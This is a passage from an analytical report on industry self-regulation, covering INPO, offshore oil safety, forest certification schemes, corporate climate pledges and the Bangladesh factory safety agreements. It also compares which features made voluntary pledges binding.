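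INPO probably made plants safer. Before the NRC acted at Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors had identified problems there that the company's own managers denied. It is much harder to say how well the same inspections would have worked if the NRC had been weak or the insurer indifferent.

### Secrecy, corrosion at Davis-Besse and dependence on the NRC

The public can't see INPO's ratings, so residents near a plant don't know whether it has a 1 or a 4, and independent researchers can't test whether poor ratings predict accidents. INPO's supporters reply that privacy makes criticism more useful. Ellis lists confidentiality, tough language and numerical grades among the reasons INPO's criticism works. Executives may speak more openly about a failing plant when journalists and lawyers aren't listening. Secrecy is less of a problem than it was in the early years of Responsible Care, because the insurer,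 which would have to pay for an accident, can read the ratings.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. It has also accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism.

Davis-Besse gave INPO's critics a strong example. In March 2002, workers at the plant discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant. INPO's inspectors had visited regularly during the several years the corrosion took to develop, but they missed it. The NRC missed it too, and had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have looked for the cracks causing the leak.

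A reactor can run smoothly while its vessel corrodes, so a high capacity factor and few automatic shutdowns would not have revealed the danger. Afterwards, INPO gave more emphasis to safety culture, meaning whether managers and workers put safety before production. Ellis acknowledges that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

INPO's power over utilities also depends on how much they fear the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in 1996 that the NRC had largely left the industry to regulate itself (POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*). It counted 76 important safety improvements that at least one plant had not made, some years after the NRC had declared the underlying problem resolved. If that criticism was right, a utility in the 1990s had less to fear from ignoring INPO than Philadelphia Electric had in 1987.

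Devanney, by contrast, argues that the NRC could disappear without making plants any less safe, because INPO's inspectors are experienced operators who know where to look. He also criticises INPO as a costly monopoly controlled by the largest utilities, and would prefer competing inspectors who answered to insurers. But Peach Bottom is strong evidence against relying on INPO alone, because INPO's experienced inspectors knew where to look and the utility ignored them.

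### An INPO for offshore oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The National Commission recommended that oil companies create their own safety institute, modeled on INPO, in addition to stronger government regulation. Like nuclear utilities, oil companies shared a reputation, could afford good inspectors and needed federal permission to operate.

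The Commission also recognised important differences between oil companies and nuclear operators. Oil companies ranged from global corporations to small independent firms, worked in many kinds of location, and competed using technology they wanted to keep secret. They worried that inspectors borrowed from rivals would see confidential designs, and that joint safety rules might expose them to antitrust claims.

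It was particularly firm that the new body must be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, which had often opposed stricter safety rules. But in 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the API.

By May 2016 the Center's members included 14 of the industry's roughly 75 operators and 6 of its roughly 17 drilling contractors, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*. The industry also had more than 1,000 other contractors and suppliers (National Academies). Only companies working in deep water could be full members until 2015, when the Center opened to the rest of the offshore industry. The cost of joining may have discouraged some companies. So may the requirement to undergo regular audits and share the results, which gave companies with the most to hide the strongest reason to stay out.

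The National Academies called the Center a positive step but repeated that the industry needed an independent body. They recommended considering membership when judging whether a company was fit to work offshore. The Center's director replied that it was already running several of the programmes they had proposed, and that nonmembers could use some of its work. "We'd love for everybody to be a member," he said (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

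The Center later changed its membership terms to attract more companies. By 2022 it represented about 75% of the offshore industry by hours worked (World Oil, 2022). It also has an official role, accrediting the firms that carry out federally required safety audits. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits it with improving companies' safety management and spreading good practice, but says the Center has not gathered enough data to assess the industry's performance.

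A later National Academies study found that companies in the Gulf had improved considerably but unevenly in managing the risk of major accidents, and that critical gaps remained (World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023)). The government had also introduced many reforms after the spill, so only part of the improvement can be credited to the Center.

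## What happened when the timber industry set up rivals to the Forest Stewardship Council?

American nuclear operators had only one institute to join, but timber companies that wanted a green label could choose between a strict code and easier ones. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, and the industry responded with its own schemes. By 2012 the industry-backed schemes covered much more forest than the FSC did. They had also become stricter after years of pressure from campaigners and large buyers.

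### How the FSC works

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. A coalition that included Greenpeace and WWF set up the FSC the following year, as Fischer and Lyon recount in *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014). Since 1996 its members have voted in three chambers of equal weight, one each for environmental, social and economic interests. Timber companies sit in the economic chamber, so they can't rewrite the rules alone.

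The FSC's code has ten principles, which cover matters such as workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights and the protection of especially valuable forest. More than two dozen countries have national standards that turn these principles into local requirements. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, describe how the checks work:

1. The FSC leaves the auditing to independent firms, which must have accreditation showing that they follow its rules.
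2. An auditor inspects a forest before certifying it and lists the changes its managers must make.
3. The certificate lasts five years, and the auditor returns every year.
4. Managers who don't correct problems quickly can lose the certificate.

A shopper can't tell from a plank how loggers treated the forest it came from. The FSC therefore issues a separate "chain of custody" certificate to the manufacturers, processors and traders who handle the wood. It also lets certificate holders mix certified wood with some kinds of uncertified wood, under a third certificate for "controlled wood".

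### The industry's alternatives

The American Forest & Paper Association, the main trade association for American timber and paper companies, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. The SFI's environmental standards partly resembled the FSC's, but they were less demanding of industrial forestry and relied more on management procedures.

| | FSC at the start | SFI at the start |
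|---|---|---|
| Founder | Environmental groups and their allies | The industry's trade association |
| Control of the rules | Members, with 75% of the votes for social and environmental interests and 25% for economic ones | The trade association |
| Standards | Nine principles (a tenth, on plantations, followed in 1996) | Similar in places, but more flexible |
| Outside audits | Required for every certificate | None until 1998, then voluntary |

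European forest owners started their own scheme in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). It endorses national schemes, including the SFI. *Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) documents competition between the FSC and schemes sponsored by industry and landowners in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden.

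A strict code tends to attract rivals because only a small share of companies can meet it, and the rest have reason to support an easier one. Fischer and Lyon cite figures showing that by 2012 the FSC had certified 143 million hectares of forest, while the SFI and other schemes under PEFC had certified 232 million. Together they covered about 13% of the world's productive forests. The SFI alone had more than 175 million acres (71 million hectares) in the United States and Canada, according to ANSI's *SFI Issues Open Letter on Value of Forest Conservation Programs* (2011).

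### How buyers gave certification force

No law required timber companies to seek a certificate, so environmental groups put pressure on the shops that sold their wood. The sociologist Bartley describes how large retailers adopted rules for their suppliers in response to campaigns that named and shamed them.

The biggest success came on 26 August 1999, when Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, announced a purchasing policy on certified wood. Lowe's, the second largest, made a similar commitment a year later. Other companies followed, including the builder Centex Homes and the building supplier 84 Lumber (Auld 2012).

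A lost contract can be a more effective sanction than a damaged reputation, because it costs the careless supplier money without hurting its competitors. But a retailer's policy is also a pledge that the retailer has to enforce. Archambault (2006), in *Making the Brand*, concludes that Home Depot's promise got press coverage but had little effect on how timber companies operated.

Buyers achieved more in Chile, where timber companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. In September 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics bought an advertisement in the *New York Times* urging Americans to buy Chilean timber only if it had an FSC certificate. Home Depot then helped arrange talks between environmental groups and Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. In 2003 the companies promised to stop clearing natural forest on their land, in an agreement called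 the Joint Solutions Project. A third company, MASISA, reached a similar agreement in 2007, and the three together owned 64% of the country's plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, contrast these agreements with Chile's native forest law, which spent 15 years in parliament.

The Chilean campaign had two advantages over a general preference for certified wood. It named the companies it wanted to change, and it asked for something outsiders could check from satellite images.

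### How the rival schemes changed

Campaigners also attacked the industry's labels directly. In May 2005 a group of environmental organisations took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that called the SFI a "historic greenwashing effort" and compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. By then the SFI had already begun to loosen its ties to the trade association, and it went further two years later:

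- **1998:** The SFI introduced third-party audits, according to FPAC's *SFI*, a page from the Canadian forest industry's association. They were still voluntary in February 2000, when the editors of a green building newsletter replied to a letter from the SFI's director, Virga (2000), in *Sustainable Forest Industry*, that they preferred the FSC's stricter standards and checks.
- **By its seventh year:** A separate board governed the standard. Conservationists, academic or professional experts, and industry leaders each held a third of the seats. An outside panel of 18 people also reviewed the programme, according to *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*.
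- **2007:** The SFI became an independent non-profit organisation, and its board took authority over the standard. The board had social, environmental and economic chambers, SFI told members in 2009, much like the FSC's.
- **March 2007:** Four auditing firms gained accreditation from the American National Standards Institute to check the chain of custody for the SFI and PEFC, as reported in BuildingGreen's *Firms Accredited to Perform SFI Certification Audits*.

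Companies that want an SFI certificate must now pass an audit by an independent, accredited firm, under the rules in SFI's *Independent Certification Bodies*.

In *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, Overdevest (2010) treats forestry as a case of standards ratcheting upwards, in which comparison between rival codes embarrasses the backers of weaker ones into improving them. Chile offers some support for this view. In the early 2000s its forestry association and several semi-official agencies developed a national standard, CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. An early outside assessment found that CERTFOR did little to protect natural forests, but the 2007 version for plantations clearly limited the conversion of natural forests. Heilmayr and Lambin think the FSC's presence may have made the standard stricter. Arauco and CMPC had backed CERTFOR as an alternative to the FSC, but after continued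 criticism both sought FSC certificates as well.

Competition may not explain all of the improvement. Responsible Care also introduced compulsory outside audits in 2005, after researchers and activists had criticised its self-reporting. Most of the SFI reforms with known dates changed who wrote and checked its rules, but an independent board can still approve an undemanding standard.

### What a weaker label does to a stronger one

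Fischer and Lyon are less optimistic about competition. In their model, an environmental group runs one label to maximize total environmental improvement, and an industry association runs another to maximize total profit. Customers pay more for greener products, but each further improvement adds less to the price. Improvement costs some firms more than others, and each firm chooses the label that is most profitable for it, or none.

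In the main numerical example, the environmental group demands 9 units of improvement. The association would demand 2.16 units if it had the only label. When the two labels compete, it lowers its standard to 1.53 units, because the firms that can improve most cheaply have left for the strict label and the remaining firms face higher costs.

The weaker label affects two kinds of firm in opposite ways:

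- For a firm that pays 0.2 per unit, the strict label adds 2.30 to the price and costs 1.80, for a profit of 0.50. The weaker label adds 0.93 and costs only 0.31, for a profit of 0.62. The firm would have joined the strict label if it were the only one, but now it chooses the weaker one and improves by 1.53 units instead of 9.
- A firm that pays 0.5 per unit would lose money on the strict label, so without a rival it would do nothing. The weaker label earns it a profit of 0.16, so it joins and improves by 1.53 units.

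| | Strict label only | Both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with the strict label | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Firms with the weaker label | None | 42.3% |
| Total improvement per 100 firms | 140 units | 140 units |

In Fischer and Lyon's example, the strict label loses nearly half its members, but the weaker label recruits enough new firms to exactly offset the lost environmental benefit. This result depends on how they assume firms' costs are distributed, which in this example is evenly. Under other assumptions, a second label can help or harm the environment.

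A weaker rival label tends to help when firms' costs vary widely, because it attracts firms that could never have met the strict standard. When most firms have similar costs, it tends to do harm because both labels compete for the same firms. In one such simulation, the strict label's share of firms fell from 80% to 20%, even though the environmental group relaxed its standard to keep them. Total improvement fell in every simulation where the group relaxed its standard.

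The industry's profits rose in every simulation, so an industry has a reason to create a rival label whether or not the label does any good.

The model assumes that buyers know exactly what each label requires. Real shoppers may think two labels mean much the same thing, and Fischer and Lyon cite other research in which such confusion undermines the value of labels. If buyers pay the same for both, companies have little reason to choose the stricter one.

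However, the model leaves out campaigns against the weaker label, which would reduce demand for it. Environmental groups ran such campaigns in the United States and Chile. In Chile, the largest companies first chose the weaker code, as the model would predict, and then added the stricter one when campaigners would not accept the weaker one as a substitute. A weak rival probably does the most damage to a strong code when large buyers treat the two as equivalent.

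### Did certified forests do better?

Chile provides the most direct comparison between the FSC and an industry code. Heilmayr and Lambin used satellite maps to measure how quickly landowners turned natural forest into plantations from 1986 to 2001 and from 2001 to 2011. They matched properties in each scheme with similar properties outside all of them, and compared how much the rate changed between the two periods. Owners across the whole sample converted about 2.35% of their natural forest a year in the first period.

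| Scheme | Estimated effect on the yearly conversion rate |
|---|---|
| FSC only | Down 0.87 percentage points (± 0.37) |
| Joint Solutions Project only | Down 0.51 percentage points (± 0.30) |
| CERTFOR only | No significant reduction |

The FSC had a significantly larger effect than CERTFOR. Its early members in Chile already had lower conversion rates than other plantation owners, but the method accounts for lasting differences of that kind. Belonging to several schemes did not seem to help, and in some tests, properties with only an FSC certificate improved more than those that had also joined the Joint Solutions Project.

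Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that the three schemes together cut the conversion rate by between 2% and 23%, although the effect was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. All three schemes prohibited further conversion, so these cuts fall well short of what the companies had promised. That comparison is a little unfair, because the second period began before most companies had joined. Even so, the schemes saved an estimated 3,820 hectares of natural forest, while owners in the study converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years.

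*The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* similarly finds that both certificates encouraged companies to obey the law, but that the FSC's also encouraged them to go beyond it. Certification did not settle long-standing conflicts over indigenous land claims and workers' rights.

The evidence from Indonesia is weaker. In Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, matched 67 villages that overlapped with four FSC-certified logging areas to 33 similar villages in uncertified ones. They compared how the trend in forest cover changed after 2006, when most of the certificates began. The FSC villages did better by 5 percentage points, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

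This method counts a break from an earlier trend as an effect of certification. If certified villages lost 15 points of forest cover before 2006 and other villages lost 10, and both then regained 5, the method would show a 5-point benefit from certification even though both groups recovered equally. That is reasonable only if the certified villages would otherwise have continued to do worse. Two years is also a short time to see a trend change.

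Villages in the FSC areas also had less air pollution and fewer reports of respiratory infections than the matched villages. But certification increased the area of forest bordering interior clearings by about 4 square kilometres on average, which probably reflects selective logging. Certification had no significant effect on the number of fires or the area of undisturbed core forest.

*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation in Mexico. The 2015 draft covered 64 forests that had held FSC certificates and 2,946 that had not, using annual satellite data from 2001 to 2012. The researchers tried several ways to separate the effect of certification from differences between the forests, including matching certified forests with similar uncertified ones and comparing each certified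 forest with itself in other years. Their data covered whole properties, so they could have missed benefits confined to logged areas.

One reason for the result may be that there was little deforestation for certification to prevent, since early efforts to promote it in Mexico focused on forests whose managers already performed well. Many forests also didn't stay certified. At least 100 had obtained FSC certificates since 1996, but only 48 had active ones when the draft appeared in 2015.

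Researchers have also studied the changes that auditors demand of certified forests, with mixed results. In a separate analysis of more than 1,000 demands made to 35 Mexican forests, Blackman and colleagues found that most concerned minor matters of procedure. A study in Bolivia reached a similar conclusion. But a study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries found that most demands required real changes on the ground. These studies show only what auditors asked for, and auditors can also overlook problems.

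Swedish inspection records suggest that audits can miss breaches of the law under either kind of scheme. A 2015 study that Blackman and colleagues review used these records to compare certified and uncertified forestry in areas of high conservation value. It found that neither FSC nor PEFC certification reduced breaches of the rules protecting those areas. The study compared forests at a single point in time, so it couldn't rule out hidden differences between them, but it found no sign that the stricter label did better.

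The most favourable evidence for the FSC concerns wildlife. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and the FSC's rules lead companies to close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on wildlife in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The researchers paired seven FSC-certified logging areas with the nearest similar uncertified ones and set up 474 automatic cameras, which took nearly 1.3 million photographs.

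The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified areas. The difference was much larger for the species that hunters prefer:

| Mammals | Encounter rate in FSC areas, compared with uncertified areas |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30 to 100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10 to 30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |

The field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified areas. This pattern fits the explanation that certification reduces hunting, since small animals reproduce quickly and recover from it sooner. Both this study and the Indonesian one had co-authors at WWF, one of the FSC's founders, but the paired design and the consistent results for large animals make the finding hard to dismiss.

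However, Zwerts and colleagues had no counts from before certification. The five companies that ran the certified areas may have controlled hunting better than their neighbours before they joined the FSC. Another certified company refused to let the researchers in. The study is good evidence that an FSC certificate predicted more large mammals in these forests, but weaker evidence that the certificate caused the difference.

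## What do voluntary codes in other industries show?

Nobody has counted how often companies keep safety pledges across all industries. The closest thing to such a count is a study of corporate climate targets due in 2020, in which 61% of companies met their target. Most other researchers have compared signatories with companies that promised nothing, and they often found that signatories did no better. Few of these pledges concerned major accidents, so they are only a rough guide to safety promises.

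### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Climate targets are unusually easy to test because each one has a number and a date. Jiang and colleagues studied targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Among the companies, 61% met their target, 8% missed it and 31% stopped reporting on it.

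Only 15% of the companies that stopped reporting did so in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of the dropped targets. Excessive ambition doesn't seem to explain the missed ones either, because demanding targets were no more likely to fail than easy ones.

In some industries, companies seem to have stayed silent about their climate targets rather than admit missing them. Only two energy companies reported missing a target, but about 39% of energy companies dropped theirs. Among airlines, Finnair, Finland's national carrier, also didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

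Companies face very little penalty for missing environmental targets. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that missed their targets saw no significant fall in share prices, press sentiment or environmental ratings compared with companies that met theirs, and no increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet companies had gained better press sentiment and higher ratings when they announced the targets. Journalists covered the announcements of 89 companies but the results of only 51.

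Publicity may have hurt a few companies that missed their emissions targets. After headlines reported that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed theirs, the companies' shares fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what investors would normally expect, though other news may have contributed. Suppose every such article costs a company 5% of its value. The press covered only 3 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, so the expected loss from missing one would be 5% × 3/88, or about 0.17%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $17 million, which may well be less than the cost of cutting its emissions.

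The companies in the study were larger and had better environmental records than others in the same database, so other companies would probably do worse. The results also come from the companies' own reports. Companies that set targets later tended to have worse records, perhaps because they had noticed that nobody punished failure. Jones considers many current targets at risk.

### Did signatories do better than other companies?

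Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University assessed American voluntary environmental programmes by pooling results for more than 30,000 firms. Firms outside the programmes did better than those inside, according to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). The Environmental Protection Agency had spent $69 million, or 1.6% of its budget, on such programmes the year before.

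A pooled average can hide individual programmes that worked, and a comparison with outsiders can miss benefits that reach everyone.

Early evaluators of the EPA's 33/50 programme knew which companies had joined, but not which of their plants were taking part. Vidovic and Khanna, in *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program*, obtained the missing data and studied participating companies' plants from 1991 to 1995. Within a company, the dirtier plants were more likely to take part. Releases fell over the period, but participation did not cause the fall.

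One possible explanation for this result is that companies that signed might have cleaned up all their plants, whether or not they enrolled them. Comparing plants within a company would then show no benefit from the programme even if there was one. Another plant-level analysis, covering 1988 to 1995, found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. So the programme may have done some good, but two decades of research have not settled how much.

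Certification schemes also have a mixed record. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 studies of schemes that certify goods and services as environmentally friendly. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those found environmental or socioeconomic benefits.

One of the more encouraging results concerns ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* used data on thousands of American manufacturing plants and found that the standard attracted companies that already performed well, and that they improved further after adopting it. Certification was therefore a sign of both a company's existing performance and its likely later improvement. Toffel suggests that independent checks may explain why the standard did better than programmes without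 them.

### When companies that promised to police themselves did so

Regulators sometimes encourage companies to find and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what happened after American industrial facilities promised to do this, using data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through under two conditions:

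- Regulators were watching them and their competitors closely.
- They had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

These conditions need not conflict, because inspections and threats can affect a company differently. Frequent inspections make a neglected promise easier to discover. But a company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away, and it can achieve that by signing.

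Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. They found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to self-regulate, which is a serious limitation for a government that hopes to reform bad performers this way.

### The Business Roundtable's statement of 2019

In August 2019 the heads of 181 companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. They said they were committed to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement contained no targets or dates, so researchers had to choose their own measures of whether the companies meant it, and they reached opposite conclusions depending on the measures they chose.

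*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compares 141 signatories of the Business Roundtable's 2019 Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation with 3,961 other listed companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the signatories in size, profitability and other financial characteristics. It counts a violation when a company was penalised more than $5,000 for breaking federal law, most often workplace safety law. In 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. Signatories did not improve relative to the other companies after signing.

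Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argue that the statement works as a signal to investors. They expect sincere chief executives to be more likely to sign, because those who sign without meaning it risk public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Their evidence comes mainly from ratings by the data company Refinitiv, which scored signatories higher than other companies on their treatment of employees and communities, human rights and emissions. Signatories' scores for employees and communities later improved. Signatories were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

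Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that signatories had higher ratings too, but they argue that such ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses and don't track its violations or emissions. Dammann and Lawrence consider this dispute irrelevant to their case because the statement still helps investors who care about the ratings predict them. That is a reasonable answer for investors, but the record of safety violations seems much more useful to someone who works in a signatory's factory, even if prominent companies attract somewhat more inspections than others of the same size.

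The Russia result is harder to dismiss because leaving a country is costly and outsiders can observe it. However, the effect was small, and few signatories can have had such a situation in mind in 2019.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite earlier research showing that almost none of the chief executives asked their boards for approval before signing the statement, which suggests that they didn't expect it to change how their companies operated. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) argue in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* that the statement was largely for show.

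### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Companies can also abandon a joint pledge long before anyone can tell whether they would have kept it. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative. Its members aimed to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments and help the world economy reach net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

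Banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election on a promise to expand oil and gas production. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). In April 2025 the alliance issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). The remaining members voted to replace the membership body with published guidance, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

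The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for investment firms, had suspended its activities earlier in the year, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January (ESG Dive (2025)).

The closure doesn't prove that the banks broke their individual promises. UNEP FI, the UN finance initiative, says its guidance helped banks set more than 500 targets for particular economic sectors, and each bank can still pursue its own. But the joint pledge lasted only four of the almost thirty years it was meant to cover. Banks had little to lose by joining when governments and investors favoured climate action, and they were free to resign once membership caused them political and legal problems.

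### Two agreements after the Rana Plaza collapse

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than a thousand people. Foreign clothing companies responded with two agreements to make their suppliers' factories safer. Both agreements funded inspections and required factories to repair the faults inspectors found, but they differed in who could enforce the clothing companies' commitments.

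Brands signed two factory safety agreements in Bangladesh. The larger, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, was a legally binding agreement between brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. It covered factories with about 2.5 million workers, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration. The other was the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which almost 30 brands and retailers signed, mostly from the United States, according to the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project (2018). Companies ran the Alliance themselves, and the unions were not parties to it.

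| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Brands and two union federations | Almost 30 brands and retailers |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |
| Share of identified faults repaired | 89% | 93% |

The Accord's figure covers more than 100,000 fire, building and electrical hazards and comes from the Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist group that supports the Accord. The Alliance's figure comes from its final report in December 2018. Just Style, a trade publication, reports that the rate was slightly lower, at 90%, for the repairs most critical to saving lives.

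These figures don't establish that arbitration made no difference, or that the company-run scheme worked better, because the Alliance had removed 178 factories from its approved list for making too little progress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). Removing the worst factories can raise a repair rate without making anyone safer. Suppose 100 factories have 100 faults each. If 80 of them repair 95 faults and the other 20 repair 40, the overall rate is 84%. If the scheme then drops those 20 and stops counting them, its rate rises to 95%.

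Clothing companies penalize a factory's owner when they stop buying from it, and the threat of this probably encouraged other owners to make repairs. But the factory's workers may still be in a dangerous building, making clothes for another buyer.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The two schemes covered different factories, which may not have been in the same condition at the start, and a single percentage gives the same weight to a missing sign as to a cracked column. The Alliance's members also faced the same public scrutiny as the Accord's, and might have done less without a stricter agreement alongside theirs.

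The two schemes also left out many workers. NYU Stern (2017) counted 2,256 factories in the schemes in March 2017, with 3.2 million workers, or about 63% of the workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories.

The Accord was distinctive in its power over the brands. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two of them at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs by the Accord's deadlines, or had not agreed to commercial terms that let suppliers afford the repairs. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* reports that one brand settled in December 2017. The other settled in January 2018.

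The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million. IndustriALL says $2 million of this was for repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, and $300,000 went to a fund supporting the unions' work for garment workers. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

These settlements show that outsiders could make a company pay for neglecting a safety promise, which nobody could do under the Frank Statement or early Responsible Care. This took a lot of effort, and the unions relied on lawyers who worked for free. Because both brands settled, the arbitrators never ruled on how much a brand had to pay to make repairs affordable. The brands' names remain confidential, so neither faced public embarrassment that might have warned other companies.

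## Which features made pledges binding?

Pledges seem to bind companies when someone outside the industry's own association can both discover a breach and penalize the company responsible. Unions had this power over clothing brands under the Bangladesh Accord, as did the nuclear regulator and insurer over INPO's members. Nobody had it over the tobacco companies behind the Frank Statement until lawsuits exposed their internal documents.

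The table compares the main cases on six features. An outside power is a body that can harm a company regardless of what its industry association decides, such as a regulator, insurer, court or large customer. The last column shows whether signatories need anyone else's consent to change the pledge's text.

| Pledge or code | Testable promise | Outside checking | Sanction for breach | Outside power | Few members who share the harm of one failure | Text signatories can't change alone |
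|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Statement | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Responsible Care, 1989–2004 | No | Optional | Expulsion, never used | No | Partly | No |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Partly | Yes | Loss of membership | No | Partly | No |
| Chemical distributors' code | Partly | Yes | Expulsion, used | Manufacturers | No | No |
| INPO | Yes, to its inspectors | By industry inspectors | Poor ratings, dearer insurance | Regulator and insurer | Yes | No |
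| FSC | Yes | Yes | Loss of certificate | Some large buyers | No | Yes |
| SFI at the start | Partly | No | Expulsion | No | Partly | No |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Payments | Arbitrators | Partly | Yes |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Yes | Of factories only | None on brands | No | Partly | No |

Many of these entries are matters of judgement. The best evidence about any one feature comes from the few cases where it changed and the others stayed the same.

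### Testable promises and outside checks

The tobacco companies' promises suggest that what a company must give up to keep a pledge matters, as well as whether outsiders can check it. Outsiders could check both the research committee and the disinterested advisory board, but the companies honoured only the first, which required little of them. A disinterested board would have meant giving up control over the research.

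Climate targets are also easy to test, yet nearly a third of the companies with targets for 2020 stopped reporting on them. According to edie's *The role of self-regulation*, voluntary schemes that meet their goals may do so only because the targets were undemanding.

Testable promises seem to matter mainly because auditors, buyers and courts need them in order to act. The unions could not easily have taken a brand to arbitration if the Accord had set no deadlines for repairs. INPO is a partial exception, since its inspectors are experienced operators who can judge plants without a checklist. Experts like these can sometimes test compliance with a standard that looks vague to the public.

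Responsible Care provides the clearest test of outside checking. No regulator or customer backed the audits it made compulsory in 2005, and they had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

In *Policing Pollution*, Gunningham (1994) studied Responsible Care in Australia and the United States and argued that audits would let companies compare one another's performance, but that this was "nothing more than moral suasion". A company willing to pay for safety wants to know that its competitors will have to pay too, and an audit does not provide that assurance if the laggards it identifies face no consequences.

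An audit can make a pledge binding only if discovery would cost the company more than it saves by breaking the pledge. Suppose a company would save $10 million by breaking its pledge and lose $1 million from the embarrassment of being discovered. An audit that raises the chance of detection from 20% to 100% raises the expected loss from $200,000 to $1 million, so the company still breaks the pledge. If discovery would cost $30 million, the same audit raises the expected loss from $6 million to $30 million, so the company keeps the pledge.

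A company's own auditors can find problems too. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe an Australian drug plant with an American parent company. Three company inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice. Insiders can also test staff covertly, as one quality manager did when he suspected that his laboratory staff were ignoring bad results. He slipped understrength samples into their work to see whether they would report them. The consequences of the findings for the company seem to matter more than who the auditor is.

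### Sanctions and the power behind them

Lenox reports that he and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme, dirtier firms were more likely to join, and in another, cleaner firms were. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply.

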